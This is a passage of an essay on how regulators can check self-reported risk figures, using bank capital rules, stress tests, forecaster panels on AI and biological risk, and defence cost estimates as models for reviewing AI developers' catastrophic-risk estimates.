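American evidence comes from large loans that several banks share. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates for 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same borrowers. The difference was as large as 1 percentage point, which could change the capital required for a typical loan by a third.

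Plosser and Santos give several reasons to doubt that poorly capitalized banks' lower risk estimates simply reflect greater optimism. The pattern remained after they allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as their attitudes to risk. It was stronger for larger loans, where a low estimate saves more capital, and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. These banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that they left out information the banks used when setting prices. None of these findings alone rules out honest optimism, but together they fit better with an effort to save capital.

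Banks' risk estimates can differ for reasons other than strategy. Federal Reserve researchers compared nine banks' estimates for shared loans and found that the default probabilities differed substantially, but only a few banks differed from the median consistently in one direction. A regulator would therefore learn little about either bank's honesty from a disagreement over one borrower, and would need many shared loans to distinguish bias from ordinary differences of judgment.

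The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes a similar comparison, in which 32 large banks assessed common sets of governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. The differences could move an outlying bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as little as 8% or as much as 12%, though most banks fell within a narrower range. The banks disagreed least about companies and most about governments. The committee suggests that a lack of data was one cause, because borrowers like these rarely default. There is even less data on AI catastrophes, so I expect developers' figures for the same risk to differ by more than the banks' did.

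The exercise could not show which banks were right. The committee found that most of the variation in average risk weights among more than 100 banks came from real differences in their assets, which the rules were designed to reflect. A low average risk weight is therefore not suspicious by itself, so a supervisor needs to compare banks' estimates for the same assets.

### Trading losses and the back-testing multiplier

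Banks report the *value at risk* of the securities they trade, which is usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. A supervisor can back-test this forecast by comparing it with the bank's actual losses. Each day with a loss larger than the forecast counts as an exception. With 63 trading days in a quarter, an accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter on average.

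Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks.

| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

Over the whole period, losses exceeded the models' forecasts slightly less often than expected, so the models would have passed a check of the long-run average. But during the financial crisis, when supervisors most needed accurate forecasts, losses exceeded them about 2.4 times as often as expected.

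The crisis surprised many people, so the increase does not prove that anyone misreported. Begley and colleagues looked at what happened after a bank's capital fell, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for conditions that affected all banks in the same quarter. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital led to 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than double the average. Taking bigger risks would not explain this, because an accurate model's forecast would rise with the risk and the number of exceptions would stay the same. Sizova also found evidence of under-reporting in a larger data set.

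Regulators had anticipated the problem. Under the Basel rules that Begley and colleagues studied, a bank's capital for trading risk was

required capital = multiplier × value at risk over ten days

The multiplier was 3 for a bank with up to four exceptions in the past year and rose in steps to 4 for a bank with ten or more. A bank with a ten-day value at risk of $30 million therefore needed $90 million of capital if it had four or fewer exceptions and $120 million if it had ten or more.

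Chance limits how well this works. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions in 250 trading days, so some honest banks will be penalized. A bank whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of recording four or fewer exceptions and avoiding the penalty.

The penalty is also mild. Suppose a bank reports only three quarters of its true value at risk. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about ten exceptions a year, and its multiplier will rise to 4. It must then hold 4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true value at risk, the same as an honest bank with a clean record. The higher multiplier corrects the understatement, but the bank holds too little capital until it takes effect, and its only penalty for that period is the closer supervision that comes with exceptions. A bank that is short of capital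 may therefore be willing to under-report now and face a higher requirement later.

The steps also give banks an incentive to keep under-reporting once they pass the limit. Banks just past the limit of four exceptions had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues explain that a bank past the limit has already incurred much of the penalty, so it loses less by under-reporting again. A smoother penalty would weaken this incentive, but the penalty would also have to be larger to make under-reporting unprofitable, because banks sometimes escape detection.

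For AI, a multiplier would work only for forecasts that a regulator can check repeatedly, such as how often testers will get past the safeguards.

### The Federal Reserve's stress test

The US Federal Reserve runs its own models to avoid relying on the banks' models. Each year it writes a scenario for a severe recession, applies its models to data about each large bank, and projects the bank's losses, revenue and capital over two years. The 2026 stress test covered 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

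Regulators use the result to set a *stress capital buffer*, which the bank must hold on top of the minimum. If the projected capital ratio falls from 12% to 9%, the buffer is roughly 3 percentage points. A bank can't reduce the buffer by adjusting its own model. Nuclear regulators also run shadow models, but the bank regulator's model directly determines a requirement for the whole company.

Banks complained that the models were opaque and that the results varied too much from year to year. Several industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024. The ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, largely agreed with the criticism and added that banks had no meaningful way to appeal. These complaints are reasonable. If the regulator's model overstates the risk of one kind of lending, every bank that specializes in it has to hold too much capital,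 and outsiders cannot find the mistake without seeing the model.

In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and take public comment on them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor and Bowman's predecessor, opposed this and predicted that it would make projections too optimistic, partly because the Fed would choose less conservative models. Disclosure also makes it easier for banks to move into assets whose risk the models underestimate. According to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, supervisors reply that they can watch for such changes in banks' portfolios and respond. That might work, but it would bring back some of the private judgment that publication was supposed to replace.

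The next dispute began in February 2026, when the Fed froze banks' stress test capital buffers until 2027 so that it could correct its models after public comment. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, arguing that the comment process makes the tests stagnate and that the frozen buffers were out of date. The Fed still ran the 2026 test. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' total capital fell by less than in any test since a reform in 2020, but that the result changed no bank's buffer.

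*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed adopted the final stress test rules on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1. The Fed will take comment every year on its scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, it will also base each bank's buffer on the average of that bank's two latest stress test results. The financial journalist 鲍 reports in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly volatility of the requirements without materially changing their overall level.

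Averaging results over two years could by itself halve the yearly volatility of capital requirements. The yearly change in a two-year average is half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before, so if results fluctuate randomly around a stable level, the typical change is half as large. The random error in the requirement falls by only about 29%. If a bank really has become riskier, only half of the increase reaches its requirement in the first year. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) makes the broader criticism in its subtitle that averaging reduces the volatility of capital requirements but not fragility.

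An AI regulator would have even less reason to average over two years, because the older result would often describe models the developer had already replaced. It could also disclose less than the Fed does, publishing how its model combines the risk factors but keeping the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models on them.

### The output floor

An *output floor* lets a bank keep its own model but limits how much the model can reduce the requirement. The Basel Committee's *Risk-based capital requirements* sets the floor at 72.5% of the result of the standard method. *Risk-weighted assets* are the bank's assets after multiplying each by its risk weight, and the bank must use

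the higher of (own result) and (72.5% × standard result)

Suppose a bank's own models give risk-weighted assets of 50 and the standard method gives 100. The bank must use 72.5. At the 8% minimum, it needs 5.8 of capital, compared with 4 under its own models and 8 under the standard method. If its own models had given 80, the floor would have had no effect.

The floor applies to the total, so higher estimates elsewhere can offset a very low one in a single area. In the committee's example, a bank's models give a total of 76 and the standard method gives 140, so the floor raises the total to 101.5. One class of loans has a modeled value of 5 and a standard value of 32. Applying the floor to each line separately would raise the total to about 108.

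Banks object that a floor penalizes low-risk lending. If the assets of the bank in the first example really deserve a figure of 50, the bank must hold 45% more capital than its risk justifies. It could respond by replacing some safe loans with riskier ones that earn more, a problem the 1988 rules also had.

But the supervisor can't tell whether the 50 is right. If the bank's models understated the requirement by as much as Behn and colleagues found for German banks, the correct figure would be about 88, and the floor would still leave the requirement about 18% too low. The Basel Committee describes the floor's purpose more modestly, as reducing excessive variation between banks and making their capital ratios easier to compare. This seems right to me, because the floor catches only extreme cases. In the German data, the average risk weight under the banks' own models was about 80% of the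 average under the standard method, so a 72.5% floor would not have applied to a bank with these averages. The comparison is rough because the two groups of loans differ, but the banks' estimates were clearly too low.

Countries have introduced the floor at different speeds. Under the Basel timetable, the floor was to reach 72.5% in 2028. The EU started at 50% in January 2025 and plans to reach the full level in 2030. It also allows lower standard weights for some safe mortgages and companies without credit ratings until the end of 2032, which partly meets the banks' objection. In January 2025 the UK postponed its version by a year, to January 2027, but kept 2030 as the date for the full floor.

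The largest American banks already have to calculate their capital requirements with both their own models and the American standard method, and meet the stricter result. This in effect sets a floor of 100% of the standard method's figure. US agencies proposed a new package of capital rules on March 19, 2026, according to a law firm's summary on a Columbia Law School blog. The consultancy Grant Thornton describes implementation across the EU, UK and US as fragmented. A bank operating in all three may therefore face different limits on the same model.

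### What an AI version would need

AI has no standard method for calculating risk, so a regulator could not yet apply a floor to a developer's risk figure. The method would not have to be very accurate. In banking, giving every company loan a risk weight of 100% is crude, but anyone can calculate the result, and the bank cannot change the formula.

A standard method for AI misuse could start from a fixed definition of the harm, the period and the systems covered. A common set of tests would place each AI model in a capability class, and a published table would give the chance that an attacker with such a model completes the work. Developers would get credit for safeguards only as far as outside testers had measured them on every route to the model. For factors that nobody can test, such as the last one in the invented misuse model, the regulator would set one value for all developers. It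 might well be wrong, but this would stop companies from choosing values to suit their own releases.

AI developers could raise an objection similar to the one about low-risk lending. A developer with unusually good safeguards would complain that the standard method gave it too little credit, and it might invest less in safeguards as a result. The regulator could respond by letting the developer pay for a better outside test. The regulator would also have to revise the table whenever capabilities changed, which in AI could mean several times a year.

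The Basel rules are stricter about *operational risk*, which covers losses from fraud, human error, failed systems and similar causes. The largest of these losses are rare and hard to predict. Banks could once use their own models for operational risk, but the current rules require the standard method. The rules also let a country forbid internal models altogether. AI catastrophe resembles operational risk more than it resembles the risk on company loans, so a regulator might reasonably begin with the standard method alone and allow developers' own models later, if developers could show that their models predicted test results better than the standard method did.

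A regulator could copy the Basel Committee's comparison of estimates even before it had a standard method. It would describe the same hypothetical AI model, safeguards and attackers to several developers and ask each for a probability, which would reveal no trade secrets about real products. If one developer's answer were a tenth of everyone else's, the regulator would know to examine that company's method before relying on its published risk figure.

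## Re-estimating with panels of experts and forecasters

Developers who give probabilities for the same hypothetical AI model all have products to release, so a regulator would also want estimates from people who don't. A panel of outsiders can estimate quantities that nobody can test, such as the last factor in the invented misuse model. How much to trust the estimate depends on how the organizers run the panel and how accurate similar panels have been.

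### The procedure

1. Write a question that events can settle, with a defined harm, a period, and a named source that decides the answer.
2. Recruit people with different knowledge and opinions.
3. Give everyone the same evidence.
4. Collect each person's estimate privately, with reasons.
5. Let the panelists debate those reasons.
6. Collect the estimates again.
7. Pool them into one figure and publish it with the spread.

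Forecasting questions are hard to word well. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A question about the invented misuse model would have to state how many deaths make an attack catastrophic and who decides whether the attacker got help from this developer's model or a rival's.

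In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists spent four months on questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they first forecast alone, then debated online in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. Each superforecaster group then merged with a specialist group for another debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts.

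According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organizers wanted to reward both accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. On some questions, they also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. This gives participants a reason to think hard about forecasts for 2100, which nobody can score yet, but it also rewards them for guessing the consensus even if the consensus is wrong.

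A much smaller panel can review a single model. For his bioterrorism model, Righetti paid six experts $1,000 each and five superforecasters $400 each, a total of $8,000. He advised them to spend about five hours on it. He chose experts whose published work disagreed, and did not know the superforecasters' views when he recruited them. After the first answers, he circulated a summary of the results and reasons, alerted people who had made clear errors, and let everyone revise their answers. A developer that publishes a risk assessment every few months could commission a panel of this size each time.

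Organizers usually report the median, because one extreme answer can't move it much. But medians of separate questions may be inconsistent with each other. Among Righetti's six experts, the median annual probability of an epidemic rose from 0.2% to 0.6% with the AI capabilities, while median expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Together, these medians would mean that AI makes the average epidemic less than half as deadly, which presumably none of the experts believed. Organizers who want to know how much AI multiplies a risk should calculate each person's multiple and then take the median.

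### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability, and for some of those scenarios with safeguards in place.

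| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders of synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine tenths of the increase, but a developer can't take credit for all of that. The last row assumes a law that requires sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. It also assumes that AI companies have measures against misuse in place, but Anthropic's filters were off on the contractor platforms for eleven months.

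Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had done so by April 2025. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall, but at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026, can't have given AI more than a 20% chance of matching them by then (0.3 ÷ 1.5). On hearing about o3, that person should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

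The difference of 1.2 percentage points may still include more than the risk that this ability adds, because forecasters who imagine AI matching top virologists may also assume that AI is advancing quickly in general and raise their estimates for that reason. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Alexander (2026) gives a political example of the same problem. If a bad economy helps the opposition win, forecasters will correctly expect a worse economy after an opposition victory, even if the opposition does no harm. A developer that wants to know what one ability adds should ask the panel to hold other AI progress fixed.

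### A laboratory trial as a check

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI-driven biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

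| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters did best, the 30 biosecurity experts came second, and virologists did worst, although the virologists knew the work far better. Perhaps people who do something every day forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, and one trial can't establish who predicts better in general.

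The trial's success rates mean that about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other. Four successes among roughly 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so AI might have doubled the novices' chances without the trial detecting it. But the median forecaster expected 27%, which was clearly too high.

The forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A developer's estimate of 0.01% and a critic's estimate of 1% would both fall within that range, which readers could not have known if only the median had been published.

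Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the answers covered a much narrower range. Parry and colleagues take this as growing consensus. But the forecasters received the trial's results and the other forecasts together, so some may simply have moved toward the group. The study could have separated the two effects by giving everyone the trial's results and showing only half the panel the other forecasts.

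The first survey also casts doubt on the earlier 1.5%. That forecast was conditional on AI matching the virologists on the troubleshooting test, which had happened by the time Parry and colleagues began their work, yet their median forecaster still said 0.3%. The panels had different members and slightly different definitions of the harm, and some respondents may not have known about o3 or may have thought that a written test reveals little about laboratory work. Still, one panel's conditional forecast may be a poor guide to what another panel will believe once the condition is met.

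Parry and colleagues also asked about hypothetical results. If a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median risk would rise to 0.7%. With 50% succeeding, it would reach 1.3%. A reviewer can use answers like these to convert the next trial's result into a risk figure and compare it with the developer's.

### The 2026 panel on major risks

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered major risks from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters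 gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts of the largest risks under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
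|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The institute says rapid progress raises catastrophic risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but rapid progress raises the risk by 2030 more than twelvefold. Developers' assessments mostly cover the next few months or years, so the assumed pace of progress matters even more for them than the fivefold figure suggests. These forecasts cover the whole industry, so they give at most a ceiling for the risk from one company's models.

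Another large panel seems to contradict them, but a much lower threshold for catastrophe probably explains most of the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) presents the three-round Delphi study by MIT and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts rated 24 areas of AI risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years for 18 of the 24. According to *Prioritizing risks from AI*, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, while the other panel's definition required about 800 million deaths. Different people answered the two surveys, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the wording mattered.

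Even a numerical threshold can leave the question unclear. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a member of the Delphi panel who called a question about harm "severely flawed". If 200 graphic designers lost a year's income because of AI, the damage would already exceed $1 million, even if society as a whole gained. Panelists who subtract the benefits are answering a different question from those who don't, and the difference in their answers will look like a disagreement about risk.

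Unclear wording can also make a forecast impossible to score. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. Insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs containing chlorine in 2007, so whether such an attack occurred depends on whether those bombings count as chemical attacks.

### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

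By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. The median of the pooled forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average participant to one in the top sixth.

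However, the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the medians did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that simple rules do well on unlikely events that do not happen and on quantities that change slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. When a panel estimates how often testers will get past a developer's safeguards, its accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a plain extrapolation from earlier tests.

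On AI the forecasters were much too cautious. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

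If these four outcomes were independent, they would favor the specialists' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. They all depend on the general pace of AI progress, so the evidence is much weaker than that, but it still favors the specialists.

Later panels have repeated the mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a question about how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI can complete with 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Alexander adds that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, but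 it had solved one by November.

If a panel underestimates how fast AI will progress, and faster progress raises the risk, the panel's overall risk figure will be too low. Asking separately about slow and rapid scenarios, as the institute did in its ninth wave, keeps that error out of the risk estimate for each scenario.

The tournament provides almost no evidence about forecasters' accuracy on rare catastrophes. Forecasters' scores usually depend on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and an ordinary question about an election or a benchmark would far outweigh the difference between them. A forecaster can therefore earn an excellent record without showing that they can tell 0.1%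 from 1%, which is the difference between the developer's figure and the threshold in the invented misuse model. Small probabilities also mattered in the worm survey, where one median answer of 0.1% determined much of the expected damage.

Accuracy on ordinary questions does not show whose forecasts of catastrophes to trust either. In the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-term risk. Among the people who predicted the results of Active Site's trial, the most accurate fifth gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18% rather than 0.3%, a small difference compared with the range of opinion.

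### Superforecasters or specialists

The case for superforecasters begins with a four-year competition that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers put the top 2% of their volunteers in teams, which beat even intelligence analysts. Superforecasters also came closest to predicting the result of Active Site's trial. They usually have no career in the field whose risks they are judging, whereas people who attend workshops on AI and biological weapons probably do so because they take the danger seriously.

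Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved quickly and clearly. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that such questions do not represent real decisions, which are messier. Someone who is good at predicting recessions may have no way to tell whether a developer's virology test measures anything useful. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were no more accurate than the specialists. That finding is more credible because it comes from an institute whose president, Tetlock, built his reputation on superforecasters.

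In the tournament, superforecasters tended to expect less change than specialists did. This made their AI forecasts less accurate, but it helps in most fields, including green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters may be losing this tendency on AI, since by spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, two years before the median expert's date.

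Organizers should recruit both specialists and superforecasters and publish each group's median separately. In the invented misuse model, specialists are better placed to judge whether the tests behind the 0.05 probability of completing the work are realistic. Superforecasters may be more useful for estimating how many attackers try each year, which mainly requires finding and counting comparable cases.

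### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

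A separate contest supports the claim with up-to-date human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant, compared with about 20 a year earlier. The choice of systems still matters a great deal, because a team of all 274 AI entrants trailed the professionals by about 12 points.

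It is less clear how well AI would estimate a developer's risk figure. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and forecasters answering them see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how much this helps. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's basic AI models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Repeating the price would have scored about 71. The best systems score higher than that and can search for evidence, which the basic models could not. But a developer's risk figure has no market price to start from, so high scores on these questions may not carry over to it.

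A reviewer most needs answers to conditional questions. Alexander reports that AI systems were also significantly weaker on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. Specialists he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.

AI's main advantage over a human panel is that it can answer thousands of questions cheaply. A reviewer could ask it for a forecast under all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions, which no human panel would agree to do, and then ask people about the few combinations that change the result most. The reviewer should report AI forecasts separately from the panel's median, because different companies' models tend to make the same errors. If ten models were added to a panel of ten people, half the forecasts would tend to share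 those errors.

### Putting a developer's figure to a panel

A panel checking a developer's figure should begin without seeing it. Righetti's reviewers read his estimates and reasoning before giving their own, which he describes as a trade-off between giving people more information and anchoring them to his numbers. A panel can avoid most of that trade-off by working in stages.

For the invented misuse model, the panelists would first receive the definition of the harm, a description of the AI models and safeguards, and the test results, but none of the developer's four values. They would privately estimate each factor and the total, then debate and revise. Suppose the median is then 0.6% a year. The organizers next show one half of the panel the developer's argument without the four values or the 0.1% estimate, and show the other half everything. If the median falls to 0.4% in the first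 group and 0.2% in the second, the argument accounts for about half of the larger fall and the developer's numbers account for the rest. In a panel of 20, a difference like this could easily be due to chance, so each panelist should also write down which piece of evidence prompted the change.

Panels should make a similar comparison for non-public evidence. Some panelists would sign a confidentiality agreement and see the developer's internal test results and misuse records, while the others would work from public sources. If both groups' medians were published, readers could see how far the non-public evidence moved the panelists who saw it, without learning what it was. The agreement should restrict disclosure of the facts but leave panelists free to publish their probabilities.

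In biology, some evidence is too dangerous to circulate even within a panel. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the tournament's organizers for this reason asked questions about engineered pathogens in a separate survey instead of the main event. As a result, participants could not debate those questions as they did the others. A developer could instead let a few vetted specialists debate the evidence in a secure room and pass only their estimates to the other panelists.

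The panel should also commit to risk estimates for different possible results before the developer's next test, as the forecasters did for hypothetical repeats of Active Site's trial. It might put the risk at 0.1% if 2% of testers get past the safeguards and at 0.5% if 10% do. If 10% then succeed, the developer will find it much harder to argue that the result is irrelevant to the risk.

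## Correcting for optimism with past outcomes: large construction and defence projects

A panel that commits to probabilities before a test can compare them with the result afterward. Governments correct cost estimates in much the same way. Sponsors of railways and weapons tend to underestimate the cost, and officials can measure the error because every finished project has a final bill. In the US Defense Department, a separate office makes a second cost estimate for each major weapons program. The UK Treasury requires an optimism adjustment, a percentage that planners add to their estimates because similar projects overran.

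### The Pentagon's independent cost estimate

The army, navy or air force makes its own cost estimate for each weapons program it runs. Under the U.S. Code's *Independent cost estimate required before approval* section, the deciding official can't let a major program enter engineering development or, later, production without considering an independent estimate of its cost over its whole life. The Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), which advises the secretary of defense, must make or approve that estimate. Congress narrowed the rule to these two decisions in December 2024. CAPE also has a legal right to the services' own estimates and any other department records it considers necessary, including classified and proprietary ones.

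According to AcqNotes' *Cost Analysis Reviews*, CAPE forms a position on the program's cost, comments on flaws in the service's method and advises the deciding official. It can also concur in the choice of estimate for the program's official baseline. CAPE and the service do not have to agree on one number. CAPE has no decision power, and the official must consider its figure but does not have to adopt it.

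The most detailed evidence on accuracy predates CAPE, which Congress established in 2009. *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems* (McNicol, Tyson and colleagues, 2005) started with 63 systems that entered development between 1985 and 1998, but the necessary documents could be found for only 25. It defined an estimate as acceptable if the final cost of buying the weapons, adjusted for inflation, quantities and added features, was within 25% of the estimate.

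| | Service's estimate | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Figures roughly agreed (17 programs) | 14 acceptable, 2 too low, 1 too high | Same |
| Independent figure over 10% higher (8 programs) | 1 acceptable, 6 too low, 1 too high | 4 acceptable, 2 too low, 2 too high |

The independent estimators were right to warn about six of the eight disputed programs, but came close to the final cost in only four. The sample is small, and several programs had unusual histories, including one the department canceled during development. Still, the result suggests that a much higher second figure is better as a reason to investigate than as a replacement for the first. Someone checking an AI developer's risk figure should probably treat a large gap the same way.

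The department funded only one of the 25 programs at the independent figure. This matters because a generous budget can look accurate simply because managers spend whatever they get. That one program still overran by 20% to 25%, and McNicol and colleagues found no sign that it had more money than it needed. A high estimate of risk may instead look wrong because it prompted safeguards that prevented the harm.

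It is harder to tell whether independent estimates reduced overruns. Average cost growth was 30% before the Pentagon's first independent costing group could influence decisions, and 16% to 18% in the following decades. But the share of programs that overran by at least 30% fell from 40% to about 20%, then returned to 38% in the mid-1990s. The Biden administration later credited CAPE with cutting median cost growth from 27% to 3% since 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 NDAA*. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because the administration was defending CAPE against a House proposal to abolish it and newer programs have had less time to overrun.

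Congress did not adopt the proposal, but CAPE has been short of staff. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Effectiveness of the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* (2023) shows that CAPE's civilian staff fell to 120 in fiscal 2020, compared with a planned 210.

### The Treasury's percentages

Adjusting an estimate by a percentage takes much less work than making a second estimate. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising spending proposals, requires such adjustments to costs, timetables and benefits. Public bodies should base them on their own past forecast errors or those of similar bodies. Bodies without this evidence can use the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald derived these percentages in 2002 from past projects.

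| Project type | Added to capital cost: starting value | Lowest value | Added to duration: starting value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% | 39% | 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% | 20% | 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% | 25% | 3% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 200% | 10% | 54% | 10% |
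| Outsourcing (running costs) | 41% | 0% | – | – |

Non-standard projects are innovative, mostly unique or unusually complex. The starting values, which HM Treasury calls "upper bounds", are average past overruns measured from an early stage of planning, so many projects overran by more.

Planners lower the percentage as they deal with the causes of past overruns. In HM Treasury's example, a specialist hospital with an estimated cost of £100 million starts at 51%. A poor business case accounts for 23% of the adjustment for such buildings, and the planners have solved 40% of that problem. They have fully dealt with four other causes, which together account for 15%. The adjustment therefore falls by about 24% of its value:

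51% × (1 − 0.24) ≈ 39%

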